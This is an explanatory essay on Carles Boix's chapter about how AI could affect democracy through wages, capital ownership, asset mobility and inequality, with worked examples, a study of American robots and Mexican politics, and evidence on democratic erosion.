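# Carles Boix on AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy

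## Boix's theory of when democracy survives

*AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* is a book chapter by Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton University, on how artificial intelligence could weaken or support democratic government. Boix dated the manuscript 19 July 2021. It became chapter 35 of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, edited by Justin Bullock, Yu-Che Chen and colleagues, and the publisher lists it among the chapters on economics. Oxford University Press began releasing chapters online in 2022 and published the hardback in April 2024. In the handbook's opening chapter, Allan Dafoe (2022) cites Boix for the danger that a fall in workers' share of income could erode the relative equality on which democracy rests.

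Boix's claims about AI depend on a theory he developed two decades ago to explain why people accept elections. In the chapter, he mostly asks how AI would affect the theory's variables.

### Why losers accept elections

Boix defines democracy as a procedure in which citizens vote on how to govern themselves, including how to distribute assets. The majority therefore determines how well everyone else lives. The winner must also be unknown beforehand, because a result known in advance would mean somebody had rigged the vote. So democracy is possible only where people accept that they may lose and have to live under policies they dislike.

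In Boix's theory, people decide whether to accept democracy by calculating what they would gain or lose, and they can accept it without believing in it. Let D be what a person expects to get from living under elections, A what the same person would get from a friendly dictatorship, and C what the person would lose by imposing that dictatorship. The person accepts democracy when D is greater than A − C, or equivalently, when the loss they expect from elections, A − D, is smaller than C.

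The expected loss depends on three features of the economy, the first of which is inequality. When the gap between rich and poor is wider, a poor majority gains more by taxing a rich minority, so the minority has more reason to keep the majority from voting.

Average income works in the opposite direction, for two reasons that Boix explains more fully in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023) than in the chapter. First, poorer voters who see markets making them better off may moderate their demands for redistribution, and if their restraint is credible, the rich have less to fear. Second, an extra dollar means less to a person who already has many, so a given tax hurts the rich less as they grow richer. At some point, blocking democracy would reduce their well-being more than losing elections would.

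The remaining economic variable is asset specificity, meaning how much value an asset loses if its owner moves it to another country. A bank deposit, unlike a field, can be moved abroad in an afternoon. A government that knows this will tax deposits lightly, so owners of movable wealth have little reason to worry about who wins elections.

A government or elite weighs the expected loss against the cost of exclusion, which is the cost of keeping part of the population from voting or competing for power, whether by fraud or by taking away the right to vote. This cost depends on the technology each side has. Weapons and information both matter, which is why a theory otherwise about taxes and wealth also covers surveillance.

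Boix first set out this theory in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), which uses game theory, statistics from the mid-nineteenth century onwards and historical cases. According to his summary of the book's empirical chapter, the distribution of income and the mobility of assets determine both a country's political regime in the long run and how much political violence it suffers. The cases include classical Athens and three farming societies of the nineteenth century where democracy came early: Norway, Switzerland and the north-eastern United States. Democracy failed in countries with a powerful landowning class. Land is immobile in all of these places, so asset specificity alone cannot explain the difference between them, and much of the explanation must be who owned the land.

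Like Boix's theory, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, assumes that politics is fundamentally a contest over redistribution. A rich elite extends the vote because the poor threaten revolution. The elite may later mount a coup because democracy redistributes, so very unequal societies can alternate between democracy and elite rule. Timing matters more in their model than in Boix's because the threat of revolution is most serious in a recession, when the poor have little to lose by rebelling.

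### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Boix. A society has an average income of 1. The rich are 20 percent of the people and receive 60 percent of the income, so each has an income of 3. Each poor person has 0.5. The government taxes all income at a rate t and pays everyone an equal transfer of t − t²/2. The subtracted term represents the waste that occurs because high taxes discourage work and investment. This waste grows faster than the tax.

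The poor are the majority, so they choose the tax rate. Each poor person ends up with 0.5(1 − t) + t − t²/2, which is highest at t = 0.5. At that rate, a poor person's income rises from 0.5 to 0.625, while a rich person's falls from 3 to 1.875, a loss of 1.125.

If the rich instead receive only 40 percent of the income, each has 2 and each poor person has 0.75. The poor have less to gain and choose a tax of 0.25. Each rich person loses about 0.28.

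Alternatively, inequality could stay at its original level while the rich can move their assets abroad at a loss of 10 percent. The rich then never need to lose more than 0.3, because they would leave if taxes took more than that. Their departure would leave the poor with nobody worth taxing, so the best the poor can do is set a tax of about 14 percent, just low enough to keep the rich at home.

| Society | Tax the poor choose | Loss to each rich person | Do the rich accept democracy if exclusion costs each of them 0.5? | And if it costs 0.2? |
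|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, assets cannot leave | 50% | 1.125 | No | No |
| More equal, assets cannot leave | 25% | 0.28 | Yes | No |
| Unequal, assets can leave at a 10% loss | about 14% | 0.30 | Yes | No |

The last column matters for Boix's later arguments about surveillance. Repression that takes few resources can undo the benefits of equality and mobile wealth, even if the economy hasn't changed.

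The poor always win in this example, so it leaves out the uncertainty that Boix includes in his definition. If the rich expected to win every second election and abolish the tax, their average loss in the unequal society would halve to about 0.56, which is still more than 0.5. If the poor instead made a believable promise to tax no more than 20 percent, the loss would fall to 0.42 and the rich would accept elections. Boix interprets the settlement between business and labour in Western Europe after 1945 in roughly this way.

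Growth is harder to fit in because the verbal argument has a gap. Diminishing returns to income do not guarantee that growth helps democracy survive. If every income is ten times higher, the poor still choose a tax of 50 percent, and each rich person still loses 37.5 percent of their income, now 11.25 instead of 1.125. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, that loss hurts just as much as before, and growth does nothing for democracy. Growth makes the tax easier to bear only if the value of a dollar falls faster than that. For example, if well-being equals minus one divided by income, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to a person with twice the income. The tax then lowers a rich person's well-being by 0.2 units in the poor society and 0.02 in the rich one, so a cost of repression fixed at 0.1 units is enough to protect democracy only in the rich one. Growth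 could also help by raising the cost of repression itself, since a rich country has more to wreck. Either route may be realistic, but Boix needs one of them.

A voter's preferred tax rate is 1 minus the voter's income as a share of the average. A voter who earns 90 percent of the average wants a tax of 10 percent, and one who earns 70 percent wants a tax of 30 percent. The tax that the median voter wants therefore depends on how far that voter's income falls below the average, which depends on what kind of work the economy rewards.

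### Manchester, Detroit, Silicon Valley

Boix took up that question in a second book, *Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads* (2019), which he condensed in a 2022 article of the same title. Nineteenth-century thinkers as different as Karl Marx and the historian Thomas Macaulay agreed that universal suffrage and private property could not coexist. By the 1950s most Western observers assumed they could. Boix explains this shift by arguing that there have been several capitalisms, which differ above all in their complementary labour, the kind of worker whom the technology of the day makes more useful to the owners of capital. He names each capitalism after a place.

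In Manchester, the centre of the first industrial revolution, factory owners split craft work into small repetitive tasks and then mechanised them, and unskilled workers replaced artisans. The same happened later in the United States, where the skilled share of manufacturing workers fell from 39 percent in 1850 to 23 percent in 1910. The 2023 paper describes the effects in Britain. Labour's share of national income dropped from around 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845, and British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all, was around 0.5 or higher in the late nineteenth century. Boix argues that full democracy was impossible in such conditions, and that at most the well-to-do could vote.

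Detroit stands for the assembly line, the electric motor and mass production. These technologies reduced demand for brute labour and raised demand for semi-skilled workers, who could read a machine's instructions, install it and repair it. Pay rose quickly, with the average annual wage in the American car industry going from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 by 1924. Large corporations also needed clerks and managers, and white-collar staff grew from 14.8 percent of manufacturing employees in 1920 to 30.5 percent by 1970. During the middle decades of the twentieth century, the Gini coefficient in the North Atlantic economies fell to about 0.3.

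This led to democratic capitalism, the combination of free elections, competitive markets and a welfare state that became established in rich countries after 1945. In Boix's account, public spending on schools and hospitals gave employers healthy, trained workers, and voters supported markets because markets were visibly improving their lives.

Silicon Valley broke the pattern because computers were good at work that follows a well-defined procedure, in offices as well as factories. This included much middle-class work in accounting, banking and travel agencies. The share of working-age Americans in routine occupations fell from almost 45 percent in the mid-1980s to 31 percent by 2014. Meanwhile, managers and professionals rose from almost 28 percent of US civilian employment in 1980 to 39 percent in 2010, as the new technology complemented highly skilled labour. American labour productivity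 doubled between 1975 and 2016, while median earnings stayed flat. Real wages fell for the bottom fifth and doubled for people with postgraduate education.

The decline of routine work was well under way before the recent advances in AI, which Boix thinks may accelerate it. In his scenarios, AI replaces either all workers or all but the very highly skilled.

These figures are good evidence that the economic middle shrank, but they do not show that the whole class moved down. Some people who would once have held routine jobs became managers and professionals, while others moved into low-paid service work or left employment. The routine-jobs figure is a share of everyone of working age, so it also reflects people leaving employment. The figure for managers and professionals is a share of employed people, so subtracting one change from the other would not show how many people moved up.

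According to the theory, a median earner who falls behind the average should want more redistribution, and parties should compete to offer it. For a long time, parties did not. In *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, a talk published by the research centre GovAI about the 2019 book, Boix showed that mainstream parties stayed close to one another while many of their voters stopped voting. Abstention in Western Europe reached about a third of the electorate and was highest among the young and the poor. This helps explain why parties did not compete to offer redistribution, since the median voter is richer than the median citizen when the poor don't vote. Mainstream parties' share of all West European electors fell from 70 percent before 1970 to 45 percent by 2010, and after the 2008 financial crisis populist parties won the support of many discontented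 people.

### Did technology do it?

Boix thinks that technology drove the great equalisation of the twentieth century. He rejects the better-known explanations that the world wars or strong trade unions levelled incomes. He holds that production and productivity "govern the processes of wage growth and wage compression", and that unions could win higher pay only because output was growing. Timur Ergen, a sociologist at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies in Cologne, objects in *Von Manchester über Detroit ins Silicon Valley* (2020), a review of Boix's 2019 book, that this account is too structural. He also complains that Boix dismisses the main rival accounts of the years since the 1970s, including the political rise of neoliberalism and the influence of organised elites, in six pages.

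Ergen has a point, and Boix himself provides some of the best evidence for it. In the 2023 paper he notes that most European countries had a similar industrial structure in the late 1940s to that of the 1920s. Yet democracy collapsed across much of the continent in the earlier period and became established in the later one. Boix credits a pact between capital and labour, which is a political cause. Similarly, computers have spread throughout the rich world since 1980, but earnings inequality has widened most in countries with lightly regulated labour markets, such as the United States. Much of continental Europe limited inequality but, according to Boix, had weak growth in private employment as a result. He also accepts that deregulation may have contributed to inequality, and he cites estimates that trade and the relocation of production caused about a third of recent job losses.

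Another difficulty for Boix's theory is that mass suffrage arrived in many places before the equality that supposedly made it possible. After the First World War, 28 countries, or 42 percent of all sovereign states, had competitive elections and votes for all men, but incomes were still very unequal. In England and Wales, the top tenth received slightly less than half of all income in 1914, and its share did not fall below 30 percent until the late 1960s. Breakdowns and war left only 13 democracies with full male suffrage by 1940, which fits the theory better, so Boix's history is more persuasive about why democracies last than about why they begin.

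The statistical evidence covers most of the world from 1900 to 2017. Boix finds that democracy is correlated with higher income and greater equality, even after allowing for fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. The correlation with equality is weaker in richer countries. Causation could also run from democracy to equality, as Boix's own account of the welfare state implies. Many of the older inequality figures are estimates that he and his co-authors projected backwards with a statistical model.

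Income and equality also rose together, which makes it hard to tell which of them has been protecting democracy. Each additional $1,000 of income per person goes with a Gini index 0.6 points lower on a scale of 100, and hardly any rich country in the data is as unequal as the most unequal poor ones. In the GovAI talk, Boix said he preferred the explanation from equality but did not exclude the others. He then raised the possibility of a country becoming much richer and much more unequal at the same time, the case for which his data provide the least evidence.

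## How AI changes wages, ownership and the location of production

AI could make a country much richer and much more unequal at the same time. Boix describes two scenarios, one of quasi-automation, in which only the very highly skilled keep their jobs, and one of full automation, in which nobody does. In 2021 he thought quasi-automation was more likely, though he would not guess when it might happen.

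### Who gains and who loses

In both scenarios, firms replace workers once a machine becomes cheaper than a wage. This is how Boix expects the gains and losses to fall:

| | Quasi-automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of capital | Gain | Gain strongly |
| Highly educated workers | Gain | Lose |
| Other workers | Lose | Lose |
| Average income in rich countries | Higher | Higher |
| Average income in developing countries | Unchanged or lower | Unchanged or lower |
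| Inequality | High | Extreme, if capital is costly |
| Asset specificity | Falls | Falls steeply |

The scenarios differ most in what happens to the highly educated. Under quasi-automation, they supply the complementary labour, so their interests align with those of capital owners. Under full automation, they lose their wages like everyone else, and the only remaining divide is between people who own capital and people who don't.

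In rich countries, Boix expects little social conflict under quasi-automation if education prepares enough people for skilled work and the economy has enough skilled jobs for them. Training a million engineers achieves little if firms want to hire only a hundred thousand.

As production depends less on labour, the politics of redistribution depends more on who owns the machines. By the tax rule in the earlier worked example, the tax the median voter wants would double from 25 to 50 percent if quasi-automation cut that voter's income from 75 to 50 percent of the average. Under full automation, a median voter who owned no capital would have no income and would want a tax of 100 percent, while one who owned half as much capital as the average person would want 50 percent.

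### Who owns the machines

Capital's share of income was growing well before the recent advances in AI. Labour's share of US national income was about 64 percent throughout the postwar decades and fell to 58 percent from the mid-1980s onwards, according to research that Boix cites. Across 59 countries, labour's share fell by 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2013. Boix reports that American capital income grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2014, while labour income grew by 0.1 percent. At those rates, labour's share would fall from 64 to about 57 percent in fourteen years, so much of the US decline probably came after 2000.

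Technology is a plausible cause of the fall in labour's share of income. In American industries that spend heavily on research, that share fell from 80 percent in the mid-1970s to 60 percent in 2011, while in other industries it did not change. But research-heavy industries also rely on patents, and a firm with a patent can raise its profits without replacing workers.

Boix also compares technology firms with General Motors (GM), but his figure for GM's workforce must be wrong. He writes that GM employed at most 97,000 people in the United States, but its American workforce peaked at about 618,000 in 1979. His figure would make GM at its largest smaller than Apple, Google or Microsoft in 2020, which doesn't fit the passage's point that modern firms need few workers.

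Correcting GM's workforce from 97,000 to 618,000 strengthens Boix's argument. He puts the market values of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook in early 2021 at 15 to 40 times GM's peak value, which implies that GM peaked at around $45 billion. That is about $73,000 per worker with the corrected workforce, compared with about $460,000 with the original figure. Facebook, with 58,000 employees and a value of over $700 billion, was worth about $12 million per worker, which is about 165 times GM's value per worker rather than the 26 times that his figures imply. The comparison is still rough because GM's value and workforce peaked in different years, the technology firms' headcounts are worldwide, and Apple pays other companies to assemble its phones.

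Boix is less sure who will own this capital. If AI is expensive to develop and adopt, ownership will concentrate in the hands of what the economist James Meade in 1964 called "a limited number of exceedingly wealthy property owners". Data could have the same effect, because a large firm that can predict what its customers want and coordinate a long chain of production has an advantage over smaller rivals. When Boix was writing, Google had over 90 percent of the search market and Facebook almost 70 percent of social networking.

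On the other hand, AI could make machines so cheap that almost anyone could set up an automated workshop. It could also make it easier to monitor work done outside the firm, which would remove one reason for having large firms. Boix gives the example of Topcoder, a platform where about 1.5 million freelance programmers, engineers and developers offered their services in early 2021. He also cites Airbnb, which lets homeowners compete with hotels. If this change went to its limit, the economy would resemble the networks of craftsmen in European towns before the industrial revolution.

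These examples are weaker than they look, because ownership can spread at one level while concentrating at another. Airbnb's hosts own their homes but not the company. A freelancer who rents an AI model by the month has a cheap tool but no share in the model.

According to a more recent preprint, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, posted on the American Political Science Association's server in May 2026, the computing that AI requires has further concentrated capital and increased business investment in fixed assets. The preprint also links this investment to technology firms' stronger interest in regulatory capture, or bending regulation to suit the firms it is supposed to control. This pattern is close to Boix's case of costly innovation. It also complicates his expectation that assets will become less specific, since a data centre is harder to move than software.

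### Is highly skilled work safe?

In describing quasi-automation, Boix assumes that the most skilled workers are the last to be replaced. He bases this on *The Future of Employment* (2017), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations. They put 47 percent of jobs at high risk, and the risk was greatest in low-paid work that required little education. The human abilities that seemed hard to automate were perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, creativity, and social intelligence.

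Forecasts of job automation already disagreed in 2021. Boix cites a World Bank estimate that 50 to 60 percent of jobs in Europe and the United States could be automated over the coming decades, and another estimate that only 9 percent of jobs in mostly rich countries are highly automatable. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* suggests that AI may affect non-routine jobs in particular, but the current forecasts it compares still differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers often ask an AI model to rate how exposed an occupation is, and the ratings vary substantially from one model to another, according to IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026).

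Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, argue that advances in AI and robotics have weakened all three of Frey and Osborne's barriers to automation. They compare the 2017 forecast with a newer score based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The score is high for writing, editing and programming occupations, many of which Frey and Osborne had considered relatively safe, and low for most manual work. This is nearly the reverse of Boix's ranking. Yet between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by about 1 percent in the least exposed.

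Frey and Osborne's older ranking did better. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in their high-risk occupations and 6 percent in their moderate-risk ones, and both groups did worse than the low-risk group. The high-risk average counts every occupation equally, so fashion and art models, whose numbers rose by 131 percent, raise it considerably. Without them, the average decline is also about 6 percent. Employment fell by about half among telemarketers, whom Frey and Osborne had rated 99 percent likely to be automated. But these data end in 2024, when generative AI was still new in most workplaces.

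Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, examine payroll records from millions of American workers through June 2026 and find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among less exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

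AI may not be the only cause of the fall in junior hiring. People can do many of the jobs exposed to AI from home, and firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely see. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* describes one study in which remote work predicted the fall much better than AI exposure did, and other papers in which controlling for remote work made little difference.

If AI is responsible, it is dividing workers by experience as well as by skill. That would pose a problem for Boix's main remedy, educating people for work that complements AI, because a degree is less useful if firms have stopped hiring beginners in the occupation it leads to.

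AI's abilities have changed much faster than employment has. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. Much of this work is skilled, and people sell similar work through platforms like Topcoder. The freelancers whom Boix imagined as the small owners of the future may therefore be among the first to face competition from AI.

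An AI system that can do a project well cannot necessarily replace a worker. Windfall Trust also reports a finding that AI agents increased the number of lines of code by up to 741 percent but the number of released products by only 20 percent, because later stages of the work slowed the process.

AI might even narrow wage gaps. In a model by the economists Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt, it does so by making tasks simpler, so that less skilled workers can compete for jobs that used to be beyond them. This contradicts quasi-automation, in which the highly educated gain relative to everyone else. The political question would remain open, because wages could become more equal while a growing share of income went to capital. The main division would then be between owners and workers, as in full automation, even though most people still had jobs.

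### Why poorer countries have more to lose

Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries. From the 1970s onwards, cheaper transport and communication allowed companies to keep skilled work in rich countries and send the rest to places with low wages. Some developing countries built a manufacturing base this way. But low wages don't attract the owner of a factory run by robots. The owner can save on transport by reshoring, which means moving production back to the rich countries where the goods are sold.

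The poorer country then loses export markets, its growth slows or reverses, and its middle class shrinks. Inequality may rise as it does in rich countries, but the government has less money and administrative capacity to respond. Boix therefore expects existing democracies to become more fragile and dictatorships to become less likely to democratise.

How much automation hurts a country depends on the industry it already has. A middle-income country can keep growing under quasi-automation if investment and innovation are cheap enough for it to move into more advanced production, though it may fall behind at first. The poorest countries have no industry to upgrade, so Boix expects them to keep supplying raw materials and services such as tourism. Full automation could be better for them if machines become as cheap as mobile phones did. Even a poor country could then manufacture for its own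 population, although the owners of the machines would take the gains.

### American robots and Mexican politics

Industrial robots already provide a test of part of this argument. The average price of a robot fell from above $130,000 in 1995 to under $27,000 in 2017, and American firms installed them in the same industries that buy parts from Mexico. In *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production*, a working paper first presented in 2025, Boix, González-Rostani and Owen (2026) study what happened in Mexico.

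They divide Mexico into 1,806 commuting zones, groups of municipalities that people commute between. For each industry in a zone, they multiply three numbers: the share of the zone's workers who had jobs in that industry's export plants in 1990, the later growth of American robots relative to the industry's workforce, and the American industry's initial reliance on Mexican inputs. The sum across industries is the zone's exposure to foreign robots, which is highest in northern cities such as Ciudad Juárez and Tijuana.

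American firms might have bought robots because of changes in Mexico, such as rising wages, which would confuse cause and effect. Boix and colleagues therefore use the spread of robots in nine European countries to predict exposure to American robots, and base their preferred estimates on that prediction. They also measure robots installed in Mexico, so that they can separate the effects of the two groups of robots.

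More exposed zones had weaker growth in manufacturing wages between 2000 and 2015. They also had lower employment and fewer people of working age, probably because some had left or fewer had arrived. The main results for crime and voting are below. A standard deviation measures how much zones typically differ from one another, and a lower significance level means stronger evidence.

| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | Effect relative to the outcome's own standard deviation | Significance level |
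|---|---|---|---|
| Homicides per 10,000 people, 2018 | +0.28 | 4.8% | 10% |
| Organised-crime index, 2018 | +3.01 | 42.4% | 1% |
| Left's share of the presidential vote, change from 2006 to 2024 | +0.98 percentage points | 6.3% | 1% |

To explain the crime results, Boix and colleagues argue that workers who have lost factory jobs give up less by joining a cartel, so cartels can recruit more easily, expand and fight over territory. Consistent with this explanation, property crime did not rise in exposed zones, whereas a general breakdown of order might have raised it.

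The index gives the stronger of the two crime results, but it counts references to organised crime in news reports, so it partly depends on where journalists work. The homicide result is small and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The paper also mistakenly gives the average homicide rate in 2018 as 608 per 10,000 people, which would mean that 6 percent of the population was murdered that year. The number may be a count of deaths mislabelled as a rate, but until it is corrected, the separate estimate for the change in homicides since 1999 is hard to interpret.

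The effect on voting is also modest, about one percentage point. The left here means Andrés Manuel López Obrador's coalition in 2006 and Claudia Sheinbaum's in 2024. Their party, MORENA, promised higher minimum wages, cash transfers and state-led industry. In rich countries, similar shocks have tended to help the populist right. Boix and colleagues think Mexico differed partly because it sends migrants abroad, so a campaign against immigration would have made little sense there.

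By contrast, zones of Mexico with more robots had fewer homicides and less organised crime. This fits Boix's view that poorer countries suffer most when the machines, and the gains from them, are abroad.

Two things call for caution about the economic part of the chain. First, wages in the exposed zones were growing faster than elsewhere before 2000. Boix and colleagues take this as reassurance that the zones were not already in decline, but the later slowdown could partly be the end of an export boom. Second, they use "reshoring" for any fall in demand for work done in poorer countries, including cases where imports only stop growing, and they cannot separate these cases with their data. They did find 184 announced moves of production from Mexico to the United States. The four main motives were automation, supply chains, brand image together with wages, and closeness to customers together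 with government incentives.

Reshoring is not inevitable either. Boix and colleagues cite research in which automation helped some Spanish firms expand and keep importing from lower-wage countries. More recently, palabra's *Tariffs vs. Robots* reports that factories have stayed in Mexico despite American tariffs, because moving them would cost too much.

The study is about industrial robots and has no direct evidence about AI. Boix and colleagues mention AI only as a subject for future research, and suggest studying India and the Philippines. The process there might be quite different, because much of the exposed work is in offices. If software takes over the work of a call centre in Manila, the jobs disappear without a factory moving back to the United States.

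The study also does not test whether democracy weakens. Voters who lose income and then vote for a party that promises redistribution are using elections for the purpose Boix's theory gives them. The growth of organised crime is a more direct threat to democracy, since cartels in Mexico use violence during election campaigns. Boix and colleagues note that López Obrador expanded military control over civilian infrastructure, but they do not estimate whether exposure to robots made such changes more likely.

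### Opening borders gradually

If AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries, Boix proposes letting people move from poor countries to rich ones. There is no world government to tax California and pay Bangladesh, so migration may be the only way to equalise people's chances across countries. He would open borders gradually because he expects a political backlash, especially if AI has already divided rich countries by skill. He adds that rich countries with low birth rates and shrinking populations could absorb the migrants and would benefit from them.

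This last argument is hard to reconcile with his own scenarios. Under quasi-automation, rich countries have too few jobs for the low-skilled workers they already have, so a shrinking workforce is no longer a good reason to admit more. Migrants without advanced skills would join the workers who are losing out, and under full automation they would have no jobs at all. They could still gain from living in a richer country if its government shared the income from capital with them, but it is doubtful that voters would agree to that. Boix and colleagues observe that workers displaced in Mexico already find it harder to leave when destination countries are automating or tightening their borders.

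## Whether wealth and elections protect rich democracies

Boix thinks AI is unlikely to cause a full democratic crisis in rich countries, even if it greatly increases income inequality there. His reasons are that democracy has never collapsed in a country above a certain income, and that elections give politicians a motive to repair social damage before it becomes dangerous.

### The record since 1800

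Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, meaning changes from democracy to dictatorship such as Germany's in 1933 and Chile's in 1973. Half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, and a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened above $10,000. At the start of this century, over 90 percent of countries above $10,000 held free and fair elections, while fewer than one in five countries below $2,000 were democracies.

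Hardly any country had an income of $10,000 per person before the Second World War, so the evidence on rich democracies covers only about sixty years. These democracies were also unusually equal for much of that time, and Boix recognises that equality, rather than wealth, may have protected them.

One of Boix's answers is that rich countries have nearly eliminated the poverty that used to cause riots, revolutions and coups. In 1850, about half of western Europeans had incomes similar to those in today's poorest African countries. Now over 90 percent of people in Europe and North America have incomes that would have put them in the top 5 percent in the early nineteenth century. But quasi-automation could bring some of that poverty back if governments did not support people who lost their jobs.

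His other answer comes from a 2021 working paper he wrote with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller. Using the political histories of all sovereign countries since 1900, they found that inequality stops endangering democracy at high levels of development. Boix thinks this is because wealthy people hardly feel further taxes. He adds that the public often tolerates inequality it considers fair, though voters may find it easier to see a surgeon's salary as earned than a dividend from an automated factory.

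### Do the rich stop minding taxes?

As the worked example showed, Boix's explanation works only if the value of an extra dollar falls faster than in inverse proportion to income. Economists measure how fast it falls with ρ (rho), which is roughly the percentage by which that value falls when income rises by 1 percent. The explanation requires ρ to be above 1, so that the harm from a given tax rate shrinks as income y grows, in proportion to 1/y^(ρ − 1).

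*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007), which Boix cites, estimates ρ from six surveys that asked people about their income and their happiness or life satisfaction. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The combined estimate is 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.16 to 1.37. This narrowly meets Boix's condition, but the results from four of the six surveys, each taken alone, are consistent with a value of 1.

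The table shows how much the results depend on the exact value. The last column covers the case where AI turns the more equal society in the worked example, where the poor choose a tax of 25 percent, into the unequal one, where they choose 50 percent. It shows how much average income would have to rise for the tax to hurt a rich person no more than before.

| ρ | Harm from the same tax after all incomes rise tenfold | Growth needed to offset the rise in inequality |
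|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the original harm | No amount is enough |
| 1.16 | 69% | About 900-fold |
| 1.26 | 55% | About 60-fold |
| 1.37 | 43% | About 17-fold |
| 2 | 10% | About 2.4-fold |

The best estimate suggests that growth makes taxes easier to bear, but far too slowly to cancel a large rise in inequality. If wealth does cancel the effect of inequality, probably only a small part of the reason is that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. The rising cost of repression in a rich country may explain more.

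Layard and colleagues excluded people with extreme incomes, so their estimate is also weak evidence about the very rich, whose opposition to democracy would matter most. *Income and emotional well-being* (2024) gives Boix some support with evidence that emotional well-being stops rising at around $200,000 a year. Above that level, a tax might not affect a person's mood. But people's overall judgement of their lives keeps improving with income, and a billionaire may resist taxes to keep power or status.

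### Inequality and democratic erosion

Boix's record includes only breakdowns, not democratic erosion, in which an elected government gradually weakens the institutions that constrain it. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, studied erosion in 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. They counted a country as eroding if its government had weakened both the checks from voters, journalists and civil society and those from courts and legislatures. They found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

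Rau and Stokes then used a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to relate erosion to inequality after taxes and benefits. For a country as equal as Sweden, with a Gini coefficient of 26.4 on a scale of 100, the predicted probability of being in a period of erosion in a given year, whether or not the erosion began that year, was 4 percent. It was 8.4 percent at the American level of 38.4, and 31 percent in South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data.

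The link with inequality held in more than 100 versions of the analysis, including ones that compared each country only with itself over time. National income mattered less. It had no detectable effect when Rau and Stokes controlled only for inequality, and a borderline effect when they also controlled for the year. In the model that controls for both, doubling a country's income offsets a rise of about 5 points in its Gini coefficient. By the same estimates, if AI doubled a country's income and raised its Gini coefficient by 10 points, its odds of democratic erosion would be about 40 percent higher.

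That calculation warrants caution because few countries have ever changed so much. The main models also assume that a given rise in inequality changes the odds of erosion by the same proportion in rich and poor countries. Boix claims that the effect disappears in rich countries, and testing this would require a model that lets the effect vary with income. Schechtl (2025) describes the wider research on inequality and erosion as inconclusive, partly because most studies compare countries and measure income instead of wealth. Rau and Stokes did test wealth, and found that the top 1 percent's share predicted erosion slightly better than income inequality did.

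Boix could be right about breakdown even if Rau and Stokes are right about erosion. Of their 22 eroding countries, only Venezuela had become a dictatorship by 2020, according to a dataset that Boix helped create. The other 21 would not appear in a count of breakdowns. Rau and Stokes also left out democracies that fell to coups, which are rarer in rich countries.

The two accounts also differ over who threatens democracy. Boix worries about rich people who fear redistribution, whereas Rau and Stokes emphasise voters who feel left behind, lose trust in courts and legislatures, and elect a leader who attacks those institutions. Inequality also deepens the hostility between parties, so people forgive undemocratic behaviour by their own side. This kind of erosion would be little affected if the rich stopped minding taxes.

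### The United States after 2023

The United States has an income several times Boix's threshold of $10,000, yet its democracy has weakened quickly. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg uses ratings from several experts per country to score each country from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179, and V-Dem no longer classifies it as a liberal democracy. The measure of Congress's ability to constrain the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year.

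Other organisations recorded a much smaller change. In figures compiled by the Pew Research Center, Freedom House lowered its American score from 84 to 81 out of 100 in the latest year, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. V-Dem's experts also disagree somewhat, and its steering committee gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score. But V-Dem rates the conduct of elections only in election years, so its 2025 score still relies on the 2024 vote. Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem called the 2026 midterms "a critical test" and said the score would fall further if the election ratings also declined.

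The decline of American democracy is evidence against the idea that wealth protects every part of democracy, but American democracy has not broken down. Boix himself warned in 2021 that AI could have "worrying effects on the quality of democracy" in rich countries. The American decline is not evidence of AI's effects, however, since Nord and colleagues attribute it to the concentration of power in the presidency.

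### How elections could repair the damage

Boix's other reason for optimism is re-equilibration, his term for the way elections push politicians to repair social damage that threatens democracy. If AI puts many people out of work, and they include the voters who decide elections, politicians who do nothing risk losing office. A dictator who is unaffected by AI doesn't face this pressure. Politicians may respond with retraining, or even with laws that block a technology. If the policy works, hardship and inequality fall until both rich and poor again prefer elections to the alternative.

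Boix limits the argument to shocks that are not too sudden or too large. Rich countries can also afford more help, and in his 2023 paper he says this gives their governments more room to reconcile markets with democracy.

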